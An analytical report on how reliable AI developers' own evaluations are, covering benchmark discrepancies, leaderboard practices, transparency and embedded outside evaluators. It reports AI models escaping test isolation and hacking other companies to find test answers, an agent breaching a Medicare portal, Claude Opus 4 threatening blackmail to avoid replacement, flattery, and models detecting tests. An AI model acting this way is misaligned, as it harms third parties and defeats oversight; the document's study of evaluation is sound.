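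The rules are stricter for riskier products. The maker of an ordinary bandage can declare it safe, but the maker of a pacemaker needs a certificate from a "notified body", an outside organisation that a national government has designated. A toy maker can rely on its own checks if official standards cover all the toy's hazards, and otherwise needs an outside examination.

Self-declaration works fairly well for everyday appliances. Europeans use self-declared kettles and lamps, and serious accidents are rare. In the United States, shops and insurers often expect appliances to carry an independent laboratory's mark, even where federal law doesn't require one. One such laboratory, UL, began in 1894 with insurers' support.

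Some evidence suggests that outside certification reduces safety faults. The International Federation of Inspection Agencies, a trade body for testing companies, bought household appliances and reported safety-critical faults in about one in six of those that makers had declared safe, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of those that outside laboratories had certified. Its members sell such certification, and careful manufacturers may be more likely to buy it, so the true effect is probably smaller.

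Self-declaration works badly when authorities can't reach the seller. Toy Industries of Europe, which represents established toy makers, bought more than 100 toys from third-party sellers on online marketplaces and reported in 2024 that 80% broke EU safety rules. Its members compete with those sellers, so it has an interest in the result, but fines and lawsuits do little to deter a company that can vanish and reopen under another name.

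Outside bodies can also fail. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The company's staff knew about visits in advance and hid the evidence. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons noticed that too many of the implants were rupturing.

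### What a list of disasters leaves out

People who want outside evaluation of AI often cite this history. Forum AI lists tainted meat, Elixir Sulfanilamide, the Triangle factory fire and the 737 MAX, and concludes that industries usually can't evaluate themselves when public safety is at stake. Brundage and colleagues write more cautiously of a "checkered track record in many industries".

A list like Forum AI's can't show how often self-testing fails, because its compilers looked for failures. If companies tested 1,000 products themselves and ten turned out to be deadly, those ten would make a frightening list. But the list would be the same if outside testers had also let through ten in every 1,000. Such lists never include sulfanilamide tablets, which reached patients under the same weak law as the elixir and saved many lives.

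The selection can also work the other way, because lists of disasters leave out harms that nobody has noticed. Investigators examine a crashed plane, but nobody can name the people who fell ill from Volkswagen's exhaust fumes. The deception might have lasted much longer if the nonprofit had chosen three other cars to test.

Comparisons of makers' tests with independent ones are better evidence than lists of failures, and their results are mixed. Sponsored drug trials tend to favour their sponsors, but by far less than the worst scandals suggest. Industry-sponsored animal studies of statins measured smaller benefits than other studies did, but drew favourable conclusions more often. Boeing's checks of finished planes gave results comparable to the FAA's.

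Makers' own tests have been most trustworthy when others had written the standard and could easily repeat the test. A kettle maker checks its product against limits agreed by engineers from many companies and countries, and an inspector can buy the same kettle for a few euros. The danger is also familiar, and one faulty kettle hurts few people before someone traces the cause. With MCAS, by contrast, the main question was how quickly surprised pilots would react to a new system, and the FAA didn't know that Boeing's own simulator tests had cast doubt on the usual assumption about their reaction time.

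Outsiders can repeat some tests of AI, such as published benchmarks. But for the most dangerous abilities, a frontier developer often both writes the standard and runs the test, as Anthropic did when it judged Mythos 5 against its own biological-weapons threshold.

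## How reliable have AI developers' own evaluations been?

Outsiders have checked developers' benchmark scores more than any other part of their self-assessment, because public benchmarks are the easiest part to repeat. They have reproduced most of the scores they checked to within a few points. Developers have a worse record on what they leave out of their reports, and outsiders can rarely check what a company says happened internally.

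### Repeating the benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compared reported scores for eight developers' models with scores from its own tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. It used the best model it had tested from each developer.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
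| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI compared its own results with seven scores published by developers and, for Mistral, which hadn't published one, an outside figure that the company endorsed. Six of the seven published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average gap was only 1.1 points and could easily be due to chance. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

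The comparison couldn't have detected a small bias, because the gap for any one model had to reach about four to six points to count as significant. It also covers only one benchmark, a famous multiple-choice test, where a company that invented a score would be most likely to get caught.

Epoch AI has sometimes found larger gaps. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on the same benchmark for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while 16 runs by Epoch AI averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't work out which ones, because the people who run benchmarks often don't publish the exact prompt.

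Donahue's *Close, But How Close?* gives a less reassuring estimate. The project matched developers' scores with outside scores for the same models and benchmarks. According to SPAR, the research fellowship behind the project, the developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with no detectable difference between American and Chinese companies. This figure is shaky because only 15 benchmarks had enough matched scores and the project's own audit listed 27 problems with its methods. SPAR's *How We Built This* also describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average.

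Most published results have no second score to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases (52%) where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. That figure includes disagreements between organisations that hadn't developed the model, and the 5% threshold makes no allowance for chance. On a test with 30 questions, a difference of two correct answers exceeds it.

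### How honest scores come to differ

A benchmark score depends partly on how the model is tested. To test a model's programming, for example, an evaluator has to connect it to software called a scaffold, which lets the model open files and run commands. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, by up to 11%, and the score of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. A developer that builds an excellent scaffold for its own model can therefore report a much higher score than an outsider gets, without cheating. Customers who use the same scaffold may get the better performance too.

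An outside evaluator's score can be less accurate than the developer's. Outside evaluators often run open models on other companies' servers, and Epoch AI found that some of these servers cut answers short or returned nothing. If the evaluator marks these answers as wrong, the model looks worse than it is. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one benchmark depending on which connection the tester used.

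Developers also change their evaluation methods between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, traces these changes on SWE-bench Verified. Its author also wrote OpenAI's explanation of why that benchmark no longer measures much. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's extended reasoning. It turned reasoning on for Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 attempts, then went back to 5 for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used only 477 of the tasks because it had technical trouble with the rest.

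Leaving out 23 of the 500 tasks can change the ranking of two models with similar scores, because a model that solves 70% of the other 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

The post mostly blames the rush before a launch. If three of ten planned runs fail for technical reasons, a team may report five runs instead of making the whole company wait. Each choice may be reasonable, but many readers compare the new number with the last one and treat the difference as progress.

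OpenAI revised some evaluation figures on the day it announced GPT-6 Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. Shortly before the launch, the page listed Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model states falsehoods, as 4.2%. About two hours later it listed 2%, and four other figures had changed. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%, so Astra's rate went from about a third of its predecessor's to about a fifth. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs. That may be true, but readers could not tell which version was right.

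A larger gap appeared with OpenAI's model o3. In December 2024 the company announced that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. When customers got o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, which had built the benchmark, measured about 10%. OpenAI's figure came from a different version of the model with more computing power. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December, close to Epoch AI's, but most people remembered the higher one. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, critics faulted Epoch AI for not disclosing OpenAI's funding until after the o3 announcement. Many of the academics who contributed to the benchmark hadn't known about the funding.

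Developers are most often the only source of results on benchmarks for AI agents, where the test set-up matters most. In the *Evaluation Cards* data, 15.1% of results on these benchmarks came only from the developer, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The safety figure offers limited reassurance because it covers public benchmarks and not the confidential tests that companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

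### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The organisers turn millions of these votes into scores, much as chess federations rate players. Developers don't run the test, but some could choose which of their results the public saw.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests, covering 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the organisers let certain companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

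To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies in between. Only chance separated them, so a developer that published the higher score would have gained four places through luck. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

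The identical copies' scores each had a margin of error of about 20 points. If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good and their scores had the same margin of error, the best score would have been about 20 points too high on average, for the same reason as in the ten-version example. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so the true inflation was probably smaller. The simulations by Singh and colleagues suggest bigger gains, but the paper's figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

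Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than its rivals. The Arena's organisers replied that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that testing fewer models than another company did not mean a developer had been treated unfairly. But Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories, and suspected that only some developers knew they could run them.

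Private testing also gave companies more data, because those with more versions in the Arena saw more of its visitors' questions. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on such data, its win rate on a benchmark that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tests, so much of the gain came from pleasing Arena voters rather than from better general ability.

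Meta went further than choosing the best version. In April 2025 it advertised Llama 4 Maverick with a score that put it second on the leaderboard. The score came from a genuine outside test, but of an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the organisers later ranked the version that people could download, it came 32nd. BusinessGhana notes that Meta admitted the two versions differed.

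### When the developer's own test misses the problem

A developer can report its test accurately and still be badly wrong about how the product performs in use. In an older example from medicine, Epic, which sells hospital record systems, offered a program to predict which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, although few outsiders had tested it.

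*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction program on the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the program assigned the first a higher risk score 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and random guessing would get 50%. At the alert level the researchers examined, the program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had it.

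Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the program to their own patients before using it. The results also come from one hospital system, and the program may have worked better at others. Even so, doctors elsewhere had been relying on the company's figures, and a hospital that wanted to know how well the program worked on its own patients had to test it itself.

OpenAI had a similar surprise in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users and praise even harmful plans. In an unusually frank account, the company later wrote that the results of its standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update anyway. Users noticed within days, and the company withdrew it. More careful reporting of the existing tests would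 not have prevented this mistake.

### What developers leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It looked for evaluations of seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, and scored the coverage of each subject from 0, for nothing, to 3, for enough detail to understand the test. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

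This comparison favours outsiders. The researchers found most outside studies by searching for work on the seven subjects, so a developer who ignored bias got a zero, while an outsider who ignored it was left out of the sample. The scores also measure how detailed a report is, and a detailed report can describe a poor test.

The developers' average of 0.77 is low even without the comparison. Some companies have also become less open over time. Meta described its tests for bias in detail for its early Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one. Reporting on environmental impact fell after the third quarter of 2023, although companies had already shown they could report it. In ten interviews with people who work for developers, one person said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said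 that companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

Outsiders can make up for some of these omissions. A university can test a released model for bias, but only the developer knows how much electricity it used in training, or how it treated the workers who labelled the data and screened disturbing content. Just 8% of the developers' reports covered those workers.

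*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The seven companies in the middle, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36.

The fall in the average exaggerates how much more secretive companies became, because the 2025 index used different indicators and added companies it had not scored before. The researchers also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, so a company could lose points by not taking part. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

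None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions may get them right from memory. Repeating the benchmark can't reveal this, because an outsider who asks the same questions will get the same inflated score. Epoch AI's close agreement with developers on GPQA therefore shows that the developers reported their results accurately, but not that those results measure the ability to answer new questions.

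Some developers have published a model's system card only after people were already using the model, or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later, explaining that the release had been experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. California has since required large frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so missing reports should become rarer, though a company can still meet the deadline with a report that has little detail.

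### Results and incidents that outsiders could not check

A published result is hard to check if the developer doesn't explain how it ran the test. In the *Evaluation Cards* database, both the developer and an outsider had reported scores for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these, outsiders had supplied only 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and developers had supplied none. The database relies on automated collection, so it may have missed some settings that companies published elsewhere.

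Outsiders have even less information when something goes wrong inside a company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped the isolated system where it was testing them. They reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three other companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test system to the internet. In one case they stole data, and in another they planted malicious software.

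Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to reveal them. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for licensed outside verifiers, so he is not neutral. The argument is also too strong for the first incident, because Hugging Face's own security team noticed suspicious activity and could have gone public. The argument fits Anthropic's case much better. Nobody detected those break-ins when they happened, and they became known only because Anthropic searched for them after reading about a competitor's failure.

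Anthropic disclosed the break-ins once it found them, but its own checks had missed them for months. A law requiring developers to report every incident they know about would have made no difference until Anthropic searched its records.

The delay was also long in Australia. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Even if he was right about the effects, the officials responsible for the portal couldn't investigate the breach or judge its seriousness for themselves for about three months.

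By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A company that has published two may have better-behaved agents, or it may look less hard or tell the public less. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't know how many cases each company has missed or kept to itself.

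An outside investigation can help, but the first one was small. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In separate exercises that year, outside testers found gaps in Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring of AI agents.

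### Bad news that developers published themselves

Developers do voluntarily publish results that make their models look bad. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, described an invented scenario in which the model learned that a company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of trials, even when the scenario said its replacement shared its values. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions in a test about people, roughly twice the rate of its predecessor o1.

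Such candour is good evidence that a company isn't hiding all its unpleasant results, but weaker evidence that it isn't hiding a particular one. A company might readily publish a strange experiment and still hesitate to publish a finding that would delay a release or help someone sue it. Meta's researchers also wrote frankly about Instagram, but only in research meant for colleagues.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each relaxed some safeguards so that the other could test more freely, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.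 This kept their false answers down but made them less useful, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more wrong.

These findings are more convincing than they would be coming from the models' own developers. Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3, and OpenAI reported a weakness in its own models alongside one in its competitor's. Each company also ran tests that the other hadn't designed, which makes shared blind spots less likely.

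However, each company had built its tests around its own models, so some differences may reflect an unfamiliar set-up rather than worse behaviour. Each also knew the other was about to publish a report on it, which could have encouraged both to be polite. Both tested only models that were already on sale.

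## What must outside evaluators be able to see, test and publish?

What outsiders can conclude about a model depends on what the developer lets them see. Someone with an ordinary account can prove that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but can't find out whether the company knew, or whether its next model is worse. Evaluators with more access can answer more of these questions, but they can also do more damage if they leak what they learn. That gives developers some good reasons for restricting access, though they also have some bad ones.

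### From the public product to the model's internals

Evaluators who test the public product measure what customers get, safeguards included. They can prove that a fault exists by finding it, but they learn much less from finding nothing, because the model may have an ability that it refuses to use.

Evaluators with black-box access to an unreleased version of a model can send it inputs and read its outputs before customers do. Most outside evaluations of frontier models have worked this way, according to Charnock and colleagues. These evaluators can warn a developer in time to delay a release, but their results apply to the snapshot they tested, which the developer may keep training.

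Evaluators can learn more from several snapshots of a model in training than from one. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Apollo Research warns that such signs can also fade later in training while the underlying behaviour remains, so the final version may look better than an earlier one without being any safer. The burden of sharing snapshots is a weak reason for developers to refuse, because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, they could use the same kind of connection that customers use and carry on training in the meantime.

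Testing a version without safeguards lets evaluators tell whether a model lacks a capability or just refuses to use it. Suppose the public version of a model gives useful answers to 3 of 100 dangerous biology questions, and the version without safeguards gives useful answers to 80. Evaluators with only the public version might conclude that the model has little dangerous capability. Testing both versions would show them that nearly all the protection comes from the safeguards, so the developer has to show that the safeguards can withstand attack and that the weights can't be stolen. METR and SecureBio have tested versions with safeguards removed.

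Criminals would also like to have such a version, and evaluators can be easier to steal from than developers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes it lost nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. The theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more serious. That is a good reason to check evaluators' security before giving them access, and to have them do the most sensitive work on the developer's premises.

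White-box access lets evaluators inspect a model's weights and internal calculations, or train a copy further. Extra training can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. The internal calculations may help evaluators tell whether a model is behaving well only because it has detected a test. Researchers can't yet interpret these calculations reliably, so finding no problem is only modest evidence that there is none. White-box access also carries the greatest security risk, because an attacker who hijacked the connection might be able to steal the weights, remove safety controls or plant hidden behaviour.

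### Documents, staff and the company's reasoning

Evaluators need internal documents and staff to question, because even with complete access to a model they couldn't determine whether the company follows its own safety policy or whether its evidence supports its conclusions about risk. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, it followed up on the arguments in the drafts and got more non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation. As a result, both the report and METR's review went through several revisions.

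A later, harsher review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, which no test of the model could have uncovered. METR's earlier research had also shown how difficult it is to get accurate answers to surveys like this.

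Evaluators need to be able to publish more than a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", because a conclusion can be true even when it is badly supported. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the company's August report. METR had seen the private version of that report and a large amount of other data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which a one-word verdict would have left out.

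Evaluators who rely on a company's records need to know who selected those records. Suppose an evaluator reads 300 records chosen at random from a million tasks carried out by the company's AI agents, and finds no misbehaviour. If the agents misbehaved in 1% of all tasks, a random sample of 300 would contain no misbehaviour only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, though that could still mean nearly 10,000 tasks. The evaluator can't draw this conclusion if the company picked the 300 records.

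Interviews can help because staff know about practices that nobody has written down. But they may censor themselves when evaluators are around, or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Evaluators are harder to mislead if they can compare the documents with the interviews, and both with their own tests.

### Four grades of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. A level describes how much confidence an audit can give, not how safe the company is, so a very thorough audit could still find a company dangerous.

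At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best existing practice in January 2026. They recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-2 auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and look at risks across the whole company. AAL-3 auditors would make still fewer assumptions, and AAL-4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

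Brundage and colleagues judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. One difficulty is that, to rule out deception, auditors have to prove that certain things don't exist, such as a secret model or a deleted log. Auditors could look for a secret model by checking records of computing power, because training one takes so much of it. But METR compared several developers and found that they varied in how thoroughly they tracked their own internal use of computing power. If a company's records are incomplete, auditors would struggle to use them to rule out a secret model.

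The organisational problem is that few groups have the necessary expertise, and companies would have to show those groups their most valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could analyse the most sensitive material and give auditors only a summary. The auditors would then need a way to check the AI system, which may be as hard as the original problem. For now, they propose funding research and running early pilots at the higher levels.

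Any audit can also go out of date, because a developer may change the model or the software around it within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and want the conclusion to lapse when any of those assumptions stops being true.

### Working inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, evaluators get access much like an employee's, usually in the developer's offices, and can test systems as the company runs them. Inspectors already work on site in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present. AI evaluators have so far worked at the developer's invitation, without the legal authority those inspectors have.

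Charnock and colleagues date the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer to March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR thought some would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed one within 24 hours. This is good evidence that embedded evaluators can find problems that others can't. But the exercise covered only part of one system, and METR's published account doesn't mention testing whether staff acted properly on the monitor's alerts.

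The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in was meant to last two days but took six. METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million message board entries to examine. One person reading an entry every five seconds would need more than 200 working days to read the message board alone. AI agents did much of the analysis, using roughly $400,000 in API credits.

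In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with continuing access. They would have desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised employee-like access too, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. The team has six members, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

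These commitments leave many details open, which Charnock and colleagues discuss at length. They want evaluators to cover at least how a developer monitors its internal agents, what it lets those agents access, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the aims their developers intended. A company's own alignment tests can miss serious problems. Anthropic's automated tests didn't detect severe misalignment in a model nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", which had a strong tendency to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

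Assessments of fixed length are the easiest for developers to plan for, but the evaluators may run out of time just as they find something interesting. If the developer also chooses the date, it can wait until it expects a good result. Inspectors of food factories and nuclear sites sometimes arrive unannounced, but that is difficult at a company that has to vet visitors and prepare computers for them. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, partly because the systems change quickly. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may grow reluctant to embarrass them. Evaluation organisations could rotate their staff, or have colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings.

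The AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for making them credible. According to Charnock and colleagues' summary, evaluators should have the final say over what their reports contain. They should also declare any conflicts of interest and deal with them, have no major business relationship with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on the result. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators should get any information they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing.

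Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the companies and evaluators had discussed having employees watch the embedded teams, and stopping evaluators from working at two developers at once. The worry is reasonable, because an evaluator may see or overhear things unrelated to the assessment. But staff may be less frank with evaluators if a colleague is listening, and limiting evaluators to one developer at a time could make it harder to find qualified ones, who are already scarce.

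Company laptops, limits on copying and a waiting period before joining a competitor would do less harm. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. An evaluator under a similar rule could be less of a risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be able to move straight to a competitor.

Companies also fear the legal consequences of outside evaluation. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. An AI developer that invites evaluators could create similar evidence against itself, while a competitor that refuses them would not. This is a good argument for making assessments compulsory rather than abandoning them, since the problems exist whether or not anyone documents them.

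Finally, evaluators need to know whom to tell if the company ignores a serious finding. METR's public account of its work at Anthropic doesn't describe a formal procedure for this. Charnock and colleagues recommend making one senior employee accountable for the company's response and referring unresolved problems to the board or a similar body. They would send the most serious cases to a government agency as a last resort, but accept that this will be difficult while companies can stop inviting evaluators.

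Embedded evaluators are also badly placed to study what happens after a model is deployed. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) object in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluators who work inside frontier companies will mostly answer those companies' questions. A hospital needs to know how a model performs with its own patients and staff, and finding out requires local records and complaints that the developer may never see. The objection is sound, although some of these researchers work for evaluation organisations that would gain from a broader market.

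Organisations that use AI often can't get information from its makers. When Michigan's auditor general examined an algorithm at the state's unemployment agency, the agency depended on an outside developer for the data and couldn't supply it completely or on time. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want developers to be required to share information with evaluators examining someone else's use of their model.

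### Who may redact

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". In October Reuters reported, from two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two days after that report, Anthropic announced METR's access, and Boero reported that the company would have no veto over the conclusions.

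METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR was allowed to say that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

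Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the evidence reveals how to speed up AI research, publishing it could make competition between developers more dangerous, and Anthropic could also lose its commercial lead. The public can't tell how much each concern mattered, and the two may be impossible to separate. Another Reuters source said that information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk.

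Amodei had proposed narrower limits, under which a developer could redact material for security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity or someone else's confidentiality, but not because it was unfavourable. "Commercial sensitivity" could still cover a lot, so someone other than the developer needs to judge whether each redaction is justified. METR (2026) did a version of this when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the unredacted original and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope.

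Readers need METR's evidence as well as its conclusions. An evaluator's verdict on the risk of losing control of AI is largely a matter of judgement, and other experts can't examine that judgement without the evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. By contrast, people accept a laboratory's finding that their water contains too much lead without asking for the raw readings, because chemists agree on how to measure lead.

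METR's account supports this argument. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. The redactions therefore hid the evidence for which a second opinion would have been most useful. One compromise would be to let a few more independent experts see the evidence in confidence and publish whether they agree.

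Kalkar and colleagues suggest publishing in tiers. The company and the body that licenses evaluators would get the full report. A business that uses the model would get the findings relevant to its own system, without the developer's trade secrets. The public would get a statement, in a fixed format, of what the evaluators tested, what they concluded and what the limitations were. Charnock and colleagues want the public to get more than this. They call for detailed reports at least every three months that include the supporting evidence and say whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

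Some developers may agree to an assessment only if they can block publication of its findings. Charnock and colleagues consider a clause that would allow this, though the public would still learn that the assessment had taken place. A developer that used the clause would then look suspicious, like a seller in Grossman's apple market who leaves a box unlabelled. If the assessment itself were secret, the developer could hide bad findings without anyone knowing to ask about them.

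### When the evidence is missing

An evaluator needs to be able to report that it can't reach a conclusion. Suppose a developer makes 20 claims about its safeguards and withholds the evidence for the five weakest. If the evaluator can report only on what it saw, it may announce that all 15 claims it examined were correct, and the developer will have improved its result by withholding evidence. If "insufficient evidence" is an accepted verdict, the evaluator will report that 15 claims passed and five could not be judged.

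Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to report missing access in this way, and to explain how it limited each conclusion. They also want evaluators to write down, before testing begins, their questions, methods and the information they need, and to record any later changes. This would make it easier to see when a developer had refused something important, and would guard against selective reporting by the evaluators.

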